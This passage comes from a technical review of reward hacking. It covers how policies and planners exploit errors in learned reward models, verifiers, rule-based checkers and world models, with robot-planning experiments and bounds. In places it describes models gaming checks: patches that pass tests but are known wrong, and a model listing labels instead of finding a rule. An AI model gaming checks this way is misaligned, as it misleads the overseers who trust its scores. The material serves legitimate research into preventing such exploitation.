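After each step, the method labels the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, with no new human judgement. If the reward model overrates apologies, the apologetic response becomes the preferred example and the update can reinforce the error. Labels from an outside source cost more, but they can differ from the reward model's ranking. A simpler variant of the method, which updated only the reward model's final layer and did not use the policy's activations, lowered the win rate in a summarising task from 75.3% to 66.9%.

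DeepSeekMath-V2, released by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in November 2025, includes a verifier that reads a proof in ordinary language, lists its faults and gives it a score of 0, ½ or 1. A verifier trained only to match experts' scores can earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score but listing faults that don't exist. So DeepSeek trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and made this judgement part of the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier produced these quality figures, so a fault that both models overlook would not lower them.

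### Replacing the evaluator with a rule

For problems with a definite answer, developers can avoid using a trained evaluator. DeepSeek did so for R1-Zero, a model released alongside its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, because it expected large-scale training to exploit a neural reward model. Instead, a program compared final answers in mathematics with the answer key and ran tests on code. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1 still needed a reward model for general helpfulness, but DeepSeek used it only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage, after finding that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

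Rule-based checkers also make errors. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, programs that compare mathematical answers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 7% to 14% of correct ones, often because of notation. On general science questions, they rejected about half of the correct answers. Two settings of the same checking library disagreed on 50% of a set of equivalent answers. Rejecting correct answers mostly slows training, though with one verifier in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the feedback was so poor that the policy learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps.

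Software tests err in the other direction, by accepting wrong solutions. For 28.5% of a sample of programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Another checker was supposed to reward models for discovering a logical rule, but it checked only whether they labelled the examples correctly. One model listed the labels one by one without finding any rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

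## A robot planner that exploits its own scorer

Bakshi and Bose measured how much true value a robot planner gains or loses as it searches harder against a learned reward model. Their planner is the single-round form of MPPI described earlier, and it repeats four steps throughout an attempt:

1. A policy copied from recorded behaviour lays out a plan for the next 20 steps.
2. The planner makes 256 variants of this plan by adding random noise to the actions.
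3. A physics simulator computes where each variant leads, and the reward model scores it.
4. The planner averages the variants, with weights proportional to $e^{\hat J_i/\lambda}$, and executes the first action of the average.

The planner searches gently at a temperature of $\lambda = 3$, where a plan that scores one point higher than another gets 1.4 times as much weight. It searches hard at $\lambda = 0.01$, where a plan that scores only 0.05 points higher gets about 150 times as much weight.

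The planner predicts with the same simulator the robot acts in, so a faulty world model can't explain a bad choice. But the planner ignores everything beyond 20 steps, which could also cause losses. Bakshi and Bose ran the same planner with the true reward to separate those losses from the ones caused by the reward model's mistakes.

Two of the tasks use simulated running robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each robot, and their choices matched the true ranking on 73% of the HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of the Hopper pairs. In the other main tasks, a simulated arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. A program that imitates an unreliable judge labelled most of those clips, and its labels matched the true ranking 86% to 88% of the time. The two researchers also compared clips themselves, without knowing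 which attempt was which.

### Harder search, lower returns

| Task and labels | Copied policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
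| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

The numbers are average true returns. On HalfCheetah, hard search with the true reward more than doubled the copied policy's return, while the same search with the learned reward model scored well below the copied policy. Hopper is a weaker case because the reward model accounts for little of the loss. Hard search did badly there even with the true reward, because the robot usually fell over later than the planner could foresee.

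The human labels gave the worst result. The copied policy opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs, and gentle search opened it in 20 of 20. But at every temperature of 0.1 or below, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Adding the second researcher's labels, which brought the total to 500, didn't help.

More labels sometimes solved the problem. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search reached 948 on the drawer, better than the copied policy, but it still scored only 319 on the plate. Search helped on the window task with any number of labels, raising the return from 295 to between 375 and 392.

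The failure also occurred after each of two changes to the setup. The first replaced the simulator with a world model trained on recorded motion. Hard search with the true reward still beat the copied policy, by 688 to 412 on HalfCheetah and 1,013 to 898 on the drawer. With the learned reward model, however, going from gentle to hard search lowered the return from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer. The second change used a reward model that scored small camera images instead of exact positions. Its held-out accuracy was almost the same (0.87 against 0.88), but hard search against it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

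All these tasks are simulated, and the reward models are small networks. The human labels come from two people and cover two tasks. Most figures average ten runs, which combine five reward models with two starting positions. The study is good evidence that this failure happens, but it doesn't show how often it would happen with a large reward model on a real robot.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

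The drawer's reward model with 500 synthetic labels ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly. Among the planner's own proposals, its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. If scores and returns are roughly normal, a correlation of $\rho$ means that the reward model puts two proposals in the right order with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

which is 52% here, barely better than a coin toss.

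Many pairs of held-out clips were easy to rank because the clips came from attempts with very different amounts of noise. The planner's 256 proposals are harder to rank because they all start from the same state and vary around the same plan. Hopper's reward model, however, did better on the planner's proposals than on the recorded data. Its scores for single steps had a correlation of just 0.08 with the true reward on the recorded data, but its scores for the proposals reached 0.66. A check on recorded data can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well a model scores the planner's proposals.

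For gentle search, the correlation on the proposals determines the gain. If the planner moves a small distance $d$, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, a plan drawn from its weights improves by about

$$\sqrt2\,\rho\,\sigma_J\,d$$

where $\sigma_J$ is the standard deviation of the proposals' true returns. This prediction was within 6% of the measured slope in eleven of thirteen settings.

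Hard search also has to make up for the noise in the proposals. On the tasks where search failed, a typical variant was 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations worse than the original plan. Averaging all 256 variants equally cancels much of that noise on the arm, and scores 852 on the drawer task. Hard search executes nearly a single variant, so it must find one far better than average just to match the original plan. On the window task, the noise made a typical variant only 0.33 standard deviations worse, and selection gained 0.7 to 1.0.

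The human labels were even more accurate than the synthetic ones. They matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that the first researcher could decide, but the researcher marked 55 of the 300 pairs "can't tell". The resulting reward model had a held-out accuracy of 0.97, the highest in the study.

Bakshi and Bose tested whether the 55 undecided pairs mattered. They labeled all 300 pairs with their true order and retrained, and hard search now opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 pairs at random gave the same result. When they instead dropped the 55 undecided pairs, the drawer never opened, even though the 245 remaining labels were all correct in both cases. The planner needs correct rankings of attempts that are nearly equally good, which are the pairs people find hardest to judge.

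In one of its two failures, which occurred with synthetic labels, the arm lifted its hand into a corner absent from the recorded data and stayed there. The reward model's estimate for the executed attempt rose sharply while the true return fell. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the extremal effect, in which search reaches states that the reward model overrates.

With human labels, the arm made the pulling motion about 10 cm short of the handle. On this task and the plate task, the estimate for the executed attempt fell along with the true return. The paper interprets this as the optimizer's curse repeated at every step. Each plan looks good when the planner chooses it, but the planner abandons it in the next round before it can succeed. The paper presents both patterns as interpretations of the data and doesn't prove either mechanism. Unfamiliar states can't be the whole explanation, because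 search still helped on the window task, where the arm spent most of its time outside the recorded data.

### How much gain a planner can guarantee

Suppose a planner has $N$ proposals, and search multiplies the weight of plan $i$ by $w_i$. The $w_i$ average 1, because the total weight doesn't change. Let $J_i$ be the plan's true return, $\hat J_i$ its score and $e_i = \hat J_i - J_i$ the error. The true gain $\Delta$ is how much better a plan drawn with the new weights is, on average, than one drawn at random:

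$$\Delta = \frac1N\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,J_i$$

The predicted gain $\hat\Delta$ is the same sum with $\hat J_i$ in place of $J_i$.

The chi-squared divergence between the new weights $p$ and the equal starting weights $q$ is

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i \frac{(p_i - q_i)^2}{q_i} = \frac1N\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2$$

Its square root $s$ is the chi-squared distance. It is zero without search, and sharing the weight equally among the best $k$ plans gives $s = \sqrt{N/k - 1}$. If $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors across the proposals, then

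$$\Delta \;\ge\; \hat\Delta - \sigma_e\, s$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. Subtracting one gain from the other gives $\hat\Delta - \Delta = \frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)\,e_i$.
2. The factors $w_i - 1$ add up to zero, so we can subtract the average error $\bar e$ from every $e_i$ without changing the sum.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of the products $(w_i-1)(e_i-\bar e)$ is at most the root mean square of the first factor, $s$, times that of the second, $\sigma_e$.

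The bound is exact if the reward model overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight that plan receives. A planner given only the spread of the errors therefore can't safely use a smaller penalty.

As an example, take 256 proposals with normally distributed scores, and let the errors have half the standard deviation of the scores. Measured in standard deviations of the scores, the gains are:

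| Weights | Predicted gain | Distance $s$ | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 128 plans equally | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Best 16 plans equally | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Best plan only | 2.8 | 16.0 | −5.2 |
| Weights with the highest guarantee | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

To find the weights in the last row for an error spread of $\sigma$, consider moving a little weight from one plan to another. Extra weight on plan $i$ raises the predicted gain in proportion to $\hat J_i$ and the penalty in proportion to $\sigma(w_i-1)/s$. At the optimum, no such move can help, so the difference between the two must be the same for every plan that keeps any weight. Solving for $w_i$ gives

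$$w_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat J_i - c}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \lambda\, s = \sigma$$

where the cutoff $c$ makes the weights average 1. The weights now rise in a straight line with the score, and low-scoring plans get none. Wang, So and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence*, had derived a family of planners that includes this weighting. The condition $\lambda s = \sigma$ tells the planner which temperature to use, and the planner can check it from its own weights.

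If the errors vary as much as the scores do, no weighting can guarantee a gain, and the safest choice is not to search. The predicted gain is at most $\hat\sigma s$, by the argument from step 3 applied to the scores themselves, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The guaranteed gain is therefore at most $(\hat\sigma - \sigma)\,s$, which is not positive when $\sigma$ is as large as $\hat\sigma$.

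Comparisons determine scores only up to scale, so the true returns must first be converted to the reward model's units. With the best linear fit, the error spread is $\sigma_e = \hat\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the score spread and $\rho$ is the correlation between scores and true returns. Some gain is guaranteed whenever $\rho$ is positive. But the drawer's correlation is only 0.07, so the error spread is 99.8% of the score spread and the guaranteed gain is close to zero.

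The worst case gets worse as the number of candidates grows. When all the weight goes to the best of $N$ plans, the penalty grows like $\sqrt N$, while the highest of $N$ normally distributed scores grows only like $\sqrt{2\log N}$. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) had proved for language models that best-of-N loses quality once $N$ is too large, and that a chi-squared penalty prevents this.

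Chi-squared divergence increases much more than KL divergence when a policy makes rare behaviour common. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy that produced hugely overrated outputs 1% of the time had a KL divergence of only 0.09 from its starting point, but its chi-squared divergence is about 200.

Bakshi and Bose tested the rule at 2,042 states, giving it the true error spread. The rule never lost, and it gained between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations on average, depending on the setting. Hard search with exponential weights gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

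The guarantee covers each choice among plans, but not where a series of choices leads. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a similar bound for whole policies by comparing how often they visit each state and action. It also proves that limiting how much the choice of action changes is generally not enough. In the paper's simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin pushed blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

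The robot tasks include both kinds of loss. In the drawer task, the planner's choices among plans lowered the return by a total of 151 points per attempt with synthetic labels and 373 with human labels. In the plate task, its choices raised the return, and the loss came from effects beyond the 20-step horizon, which the bound doesn't cover.

### Comparing the repairs

A deployed planner doesn't know its error spread. One way to estimate it is to train five reward models and see how much they disagree, but this gave estimates up to 2.8 times too low, because models trained on the same labels share mistakes. The alternative in the study is to calibrate on the planner's own proposals. Someone ranks 100 pairs of them, and the share $c$ that the reward model orders the same way gives an estimated correlation

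$$\hat\rho = \sin\left(\pi\left(c - \tfrac12\right)\right)$$

The planner sets $\sigma = \hat\sigma\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$, or stops searching if $\hat\rho$ is zero or negative. For example, if the reward model agrees on 70 of the 100 pairs, $\hat\rho$ is 0.59 and $\sigma$ is 81% of the score spread. With only 100 pairs, the agreement rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, which makes the correlation uncertain by about 0.15.

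The cautious ensemble in the table below scores each plan by the average of five reward models minus their standard deviation. The first three rows use hard search, and the calibrated rule sets its own temperature:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
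| Chi-squared weights, average of five models | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Copied policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |

With synthetic labels, the cautious ensemble fixed the drawer task, opening the drawer in all 10 runs. In that case, the arm had been moving into unfamiliar states, where the ensemble's five models disagreed. The ensemble made little difference elsewhere, where the models mostly agreed.

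The calibrated rule succeeded in all 50 runs of each of the three arm settings, though with human labels it did so by switching search off. It never beat the copied policy on the arm, so a user would have done better not to plan in those settings. An automatic temperature that needed no calibration did best on the two running robots, with results of 521 and 569, but it never opened the drawer with human labels.

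The calibration also depends on an accurate judge. The results in the table used the simulator's true returns to rank the 100 pairs. When the researcher who had labelled the training clips ranked them instead, the planner searched too hard and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it barely searched and succeeded in all 10. Both researchers had called about 70% of the pairs ties. The remaining pairs were mostly easy, which made the reward model look better than it was. Correcting for the ties raised the first researcher's result to 10 of 10. A person who ranks the calibration pairs may overlook the same things as whoever labelled the training clips, so an independent judge is safer.

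Labelling the planner's own attempts helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a reward model on 250 synthetic labels, let the planner search against it, and used another 250 labels on the resulting attempts. Hard search then scored 834 on the drawer task, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from the original recordings. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, which was about the same as with 2,000 ordinary labels and higher than the copied policy's score.

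*UBP2 (2026)* uses deliberate optimism to collect such labels. While feedback is available, its planner favours plans its models are uncertain about, and afterwards a learned policy takes over. Bakshi and Bose based a planner on this idea. It was the strongest of all with the true reward, but with the learned reward model it scored 68 on the plate and never succeeded. The collapse persisted without the optimism, so a stronger optimiser was probably enough to cause it.

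### Best-of-N with a learned robot verifier

Large robot policies usually use a simpler form of search, best-of-N over short motions, in which a learned evaluator called a verifier scores the candidates. Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, trained a verifier on 20 million synthetic comparisons, each favouring the motion closer to what a human demonstrator had done. Using it to choose among 16 candidates raised a real arm's success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 35% to 60%, in 40 attempts per method.

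An older value function in the same study chose worse motions when given more than eight candidates, while the new verifier's choices kept improving up to 64. That comparison measured only how close the motions were to the demonstrator's, which is also what the verifier had learned to predict, so it is weaker evidence against reward hacking than a rising success rate would be.

*DiVeR* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured success on ten long simulated tasks, where it rose from 83.5% with one sampled motion to 84.0% with four and 89.3% with 32. On a real arm, 16 samples raised success from 58.3% to 71.9%. The verifier learned from the policy's own successes and failures, with extra weight on moments when the sampled motions differed most, so it trained on the kind of choices it would later have to make.

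Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, report that building a verifier brought gains of 22% on familiar simulated tasks and 13% on unfamiliar ones, compared with training the policy further on the same data. The method includes rewording the instruction in several ways, which gives the verifier more varied motions to choose from.

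Bakshi and Bose found that selecting actions with a verifier can hurt performance when the verifier has little training data. They generated candidates by adding noise to the copied policy's action. A single noisy action scored 755 on the drawer and 878 on the plate, but selecting from 16 candidates with a verifier trained on 500 comparisons lowered the scores to 530 and 375. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat a single noisy action for every number of candidates they tried.

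Average results can hide such reversals. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a physics simulator as the verifier and planted errors in it, such as an arm that responded too strongly. Across 60 simulated cases, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty verifiers, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier. The errors had a larger effect on safety violations: a perfect verifier cut the share of attempts with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5%, but the faulty ones cut it only to 9.1%.

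In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked this group after seeing the results, but a larger set of runs showed a similar drop, from 77% to 64%. They also tried a filter that rejected every motion the verifier predicted to be unsafe. With noise in the predicted object positions, the number of unsafe motions that passed the filter and were selected rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Choosing at random among the high scorers, a weaker form of search, raised safe completion by about four percentage points under two of the three kinds of error and by one under the third.

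Developers can't yet look up how many candidates a planner can score with a given verifier before it starts exploiting the verifier's errors. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 robot verifiers and found this question largely unexplored, although *CriticHack* has since measured the damage from training against two of them. *No Free Checker* proposes scoring a policy before and after optimisation, using both the verifier it was optimised against and a panel of verifiers that played no part in the optimisation. Dividing the rise in the panel's score by the rise in the verifier's score estimates what fraction of the improvement is real, provided the panel doesn't share the verifier's errors.

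## How planners exploit errors in a world model

A perfect evaluator still gives a bad plan a high score if the world model predicts the wrong outcome. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) encountered this problem in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* when they trained an agent entirely inside a learned imitation of the video game Doom. In their version of the game, the agent has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across the room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game.

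Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of Doom in which the agent moved at random. They trained one network to compress each picture into a short list of numbers, and another to predict the next list and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then tuned a small controller to survive as long as possible in the predicted game. In some of these predicted games, the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they started to form, which doesn't work in real Doom.

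The world model outputs probabilities for what comes next, and a temperature setting determines how random the sampled futures are. (This temperature has nothing to do with search strength, unlike the planner's $\lambda$.) Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
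|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random movement | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the agent did. The controller got a nearly perfect score without learning to dodge, and in the real game it did slightly worse than random movement. Raising the temperature added randomness, which brought the fireballs back and made tricks that relied on exact predictions less reliable. When the temperature was too high, the learned game became harder than the real one. The best temperature, 1.15, couldn't be identified from scores in the learned game, so finding it required tests in the real game.

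### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's value in a model can be from its true value. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. For example, if a gripper slips off a handle 5% of the time and the model predicts 2%, the misplaced share is 3%. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model gets them right, then for every policy

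$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V$ is the true value and $\hat V$ the value in the model. Reward errors of up to $\epsilon$ per step would add $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

The effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ enters twice because a longer plan has more steps at which a prediction can go wrong, and each wrong prediction affects more of the later rewards. If the model wrongly predicts that the fingers will close around the drawer handle, all its later predictions are based on a grip that doesn't exist.

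Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improved the limit. The usual proof adds $\delta$ at every step, and over a long plan the misplaced probability comes to more than 100%. They instead tracked how much the real and predicted distributions over states still overlap. After $t$ steps, the overlap is at least $(1-\delta)^t$. With $\delta = 0.01$, that is 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. Writing $h$ for the effective horizon, the improved limit is

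$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\delta\,h(h-1)}{1 + \delta(h-1)}$$

The numerator is the original limit. With $\delta = 0.01$, the two compare as follows:

| Effective horizon (also the largest possible return) | Original limit | Improved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

No general limit can be lower than the improved one, because a simple example reaches it. Suppose an agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, while the model predicts that at each step the agent will move, with probability $\delta$, to a state that gives no reward. The model's error then has the same effect as reducing the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\delta)$.

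Both limits apply to a policy chosen in advance. A planner picks the policy $\hat\pi$ that does best in the model, which may do worse in reality than the truly best policy $\pi^*$. Since $\hat\pi$ has at least as high a value in the model as $\pi^*$,

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \left(V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\pi^*}\right) + \left(\hat V^{\hat\pi} - V^{\hat\pi}\right)$$

and the loss is at most twice the limit for a single policy. At an effective horizon of 10 and $\delta = 0.01$, a planner gives up at most 1.7 out of a possible 10.

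This guarantee is hard to use with a trained model, because $\delta$ is the model's largest error over all states and actions. A model of the drawer may be right about 99.9% of recorded motions and badly wrong about a motion nobody has recorded. A planner that searches widely will try such motions.

### Opposite rankings

An error in a predicted value does no harm if the planner makes the same choice anyway. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define model exploitation by rankings. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's value in reality and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

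$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

They adapted this from a definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). In that definition, the world stays the same, and a true reward function and a proxy rank two policies in opposite order.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. If the proxy also counts the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room it counts.

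That holds only if the robot can't choose at random whether to clean a room. If it can, cleaning the attic 60% of the time scores 0.6 on the second proxy and is worth 0.6, while cleaning the attic half the time and the kitchen every time scores only 0.5 but is worth 1.5. Random choices therefore create a reversed pair, in which the less valuable behavior gets the higher proxy score.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that this happens in general, with imperfect world models as well as with imperfect rewards. They assume a finite number of states and actions, and a set of policies that includes at least one policy together with all those whose action probabilities differ from it slightly. At any such policy, let $g$ be the gradient of the true value, which is the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises it fastest, and let $\hat g$ be the gradient of the value in the model.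 If neither is zero and the angle $\theta$ between them isn't zero either, consider the direction

$$v = \frac{g}{|g|} - \frac{\hat g}{|\hat g|}$$

A small step along $v$ raises the true value, because $g\cdot v = |g|(1-\cos\theta)$ is positive, and lowers the value in the model, because $\hat g\cdot v = -|\hat g|(1-\cos\theta)$ is negative. A small step forward therefore gives a policy with a higher true value than a small step back, but a lower value in the model.

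The only way to avoid this is for the gradients to point the same way throughout the neighbourhood. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in one small region forces agreement everywhere, and the model then ranks every pair of policies correctly. Any model that gets some ranking wrong is therefore exploitable within every such neighbourhood, except in the degenerate case where all policies have the same value. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets contain small neighbourhoods too.

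A planner that chooses from a fixed list of policies escapes the argument, since a list contains no neighbourhoods. For rewards, this is good news. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite list, some proxy differs from the true reward in its rankings without reversing any of them. Imagine turning the true reward gradually into its exact opposite. Some ranking has to flip along the way, and at the moment the first pair ties, the reward has lost a distinction but reversed nothing. (Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the proof needs one more mild condition, which rules out lists whose policies differ along only a single dimension of behaviour.)

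The same trick fails for world models, because transition probabilities can't be negative, so their signs can't be reversed. A policy's value also depends on them in a more complicated way than on rewards. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an example with two states, in each of which one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so in only one of the states. Every possible world model ranks these three policies in the same order, so no model can rank them differently and still be safe. This also means that no faulty model could mislead a planner choosing among the three. The example shows that the guarantee for rewards doesn't extend to world models, but it doesn't show how often a finite list of policies protects a planner from a faulty model.

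The theorem also doesn't show that a planner will find a reversed pair or lose much if it does. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards, and add that a reversal matters little if training would never have found the better policy. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change.

A model with a larger error doesn't always produce larger reversals. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared several models of a three-state world at an effective horizon of 10, using policies with one adjustable probability. One model misplaced up to 81% of the probability and reversed the ranking of some pairs of policies, but never by more than 0.66. Another misplaced up to 64% and reversed a pair by 4.35. A model with an error of 14% ranked all the policies correctly.

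### A safe horizon

For practical purposes, it may be enough to rule out large reversals. Call a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ if reality prefers one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ and the model prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. The model must then have misjudged the two policies by more than $2\varepsilon$ in total, and so at least one of them by more than $\varepsilon$. If the improved simulation lemma limits every error to $\varepsilon$, no such reversal exists. Solving for the effective horizon at which the limit equals $\varepsilon$ gives what Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the safe horizon:

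$$H = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta} + \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$, which is the most an agent can earn in one step, this simplifies to

$$H = 1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt\delta}$$

A worst-case error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore extends the safe horizon only about tenfold.

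The result looks harsher than it is because a fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows. A reversal of 1 is 9% of the largest possible return at a horizon of 11, but 1% at a horizon of 101. If the tolerance is instead a tenth of the largest possible return, the same equation gives $H = 1 + 1/(9\delta)$, which allows a horizon of 12 for an error of 0.01 and about 1,100 for an error of 0.0001.

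Shortening the effective horizon also reduces the weight of distant rewards. At a horizon of 11, a reward 50 steps away keeps less than 1% of its weight, so whether the drawer ended up open would hardly affect the agent's choice of actions. Most systems keep a long effective horizon and try to limit the damage from model errors in other ways.

### Short rollouts and long ones

One common way to limit this exploitation is to simulate only a few steps, as Hansen and colleagues do. *Dream-MPC* (2026) does the same and also replans at every step. It reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns over 30 test episodes of a simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and attributes this to the short horizon and constant replanning. That explanation is plausible, but one task is weak evidence.

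A policy that trains inside the model gets no new observations to correct it. Starting each simulated attempt, or rollout, from a recorded state partly makes up for this, because errors have less time to grow. According to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), WoVR, a method for training robot policies, starts rollouts from key moments in recordings for this reason.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that short rollouts can worsen overestimation. They study agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. In this setting, value functions tend to overrate actions that the recordings don't contain, and a short rollout relies almost entirely on the value function. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value estimate at the end of the rollout keeps 95% of its weight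 after five steps but only 8% after 256. A long rollout therefore relies mostly on predicted rewards, which are more trustworthy as long as the model stays accurate.

The Neubay agent usually uses rollouts of 64 to 512 steps and cuts them off where the world model becomes too uncertain. Over 33 sets of recordings, it performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it got the best results to date on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because they badly overestimated values. The best rollout length therefore depends on whether the world model or the value function is worse, but the safe horizon is based only on the world model.

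### Measuring what the model doesn't know

An agent needs an estimate of the model's error to cut off a rollout in the right place, and this estimate usually comes from an ensemble. Developers train several world models on the same recordings, starting from different random weights, and measure how much their predictions differ. If $\mu_n(s,a)$ is model $n$'s prediction for state $s$ and action $a$, the uncertainty $U(s,a)$ is the standard deviation of the predictions across the models. The predictions tend to differ more where there are fewer recordings.

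Many methods make the agent avoid the places where they disagree. MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,U(s,a)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A plan that relies on a doubtful prediction now has to promise enough extra reward to make up for the doubt. MOReL, from the same year, treats highly uncertain transitions as leading to a dead end that the agent can't leave, which makes entering them unattractive however good the predictions look.

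Ni and colleagues use a choice between two slot machines to show how such caution can hurt an agent. The recordings cover only one machine, which pays out half the time. In an ensemble trained on them, the models' predictions differ about ten times as much for the other machine. If the penalty for disagreement is large enough, the agent always plays the familiar machine, even if the other one nearly always pays. Neubay instead treats each model in the ensemble as a possible world and trains a policy with memory to do well on average across them. That policy tries the unfamiliar machine a few times and then settles on the better one, losing a little if the unfamiliar machine is worse.

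This argument is good when a brief trial does no harm, but poor for a robot that could break something on its first attempt. Ni and colleagues find that their approach does best when the recordings show poor behaviour, which leaves the most room for improvement. When the recorded behaviour is already good, there is less reason to depart from it.

Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of error. Bakshi and Bose found that reward models trained on the same labels shared mistakes, so their disagreement understated the error. World models trained on the same recordings can share mistakes too. If no recording shows a gripper missing a thin object, every model in the ensemble may predict a successful grasp.

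Recent robot systems apply the penalty to parts of a simulated attempt. *HaWMPO* (2026) gives less weight to segments where the predicted video contains severe hallucinations, so that they distort policy training less. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* notes that nobody knows how strict such filters should be. A strict filter throws away useful simulated experience, and a loose one lets in states the model can't predict. The survey recommends treating the share of simulated experience that a filter accepts as part of the result.

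### Correcting the model where the planner goes

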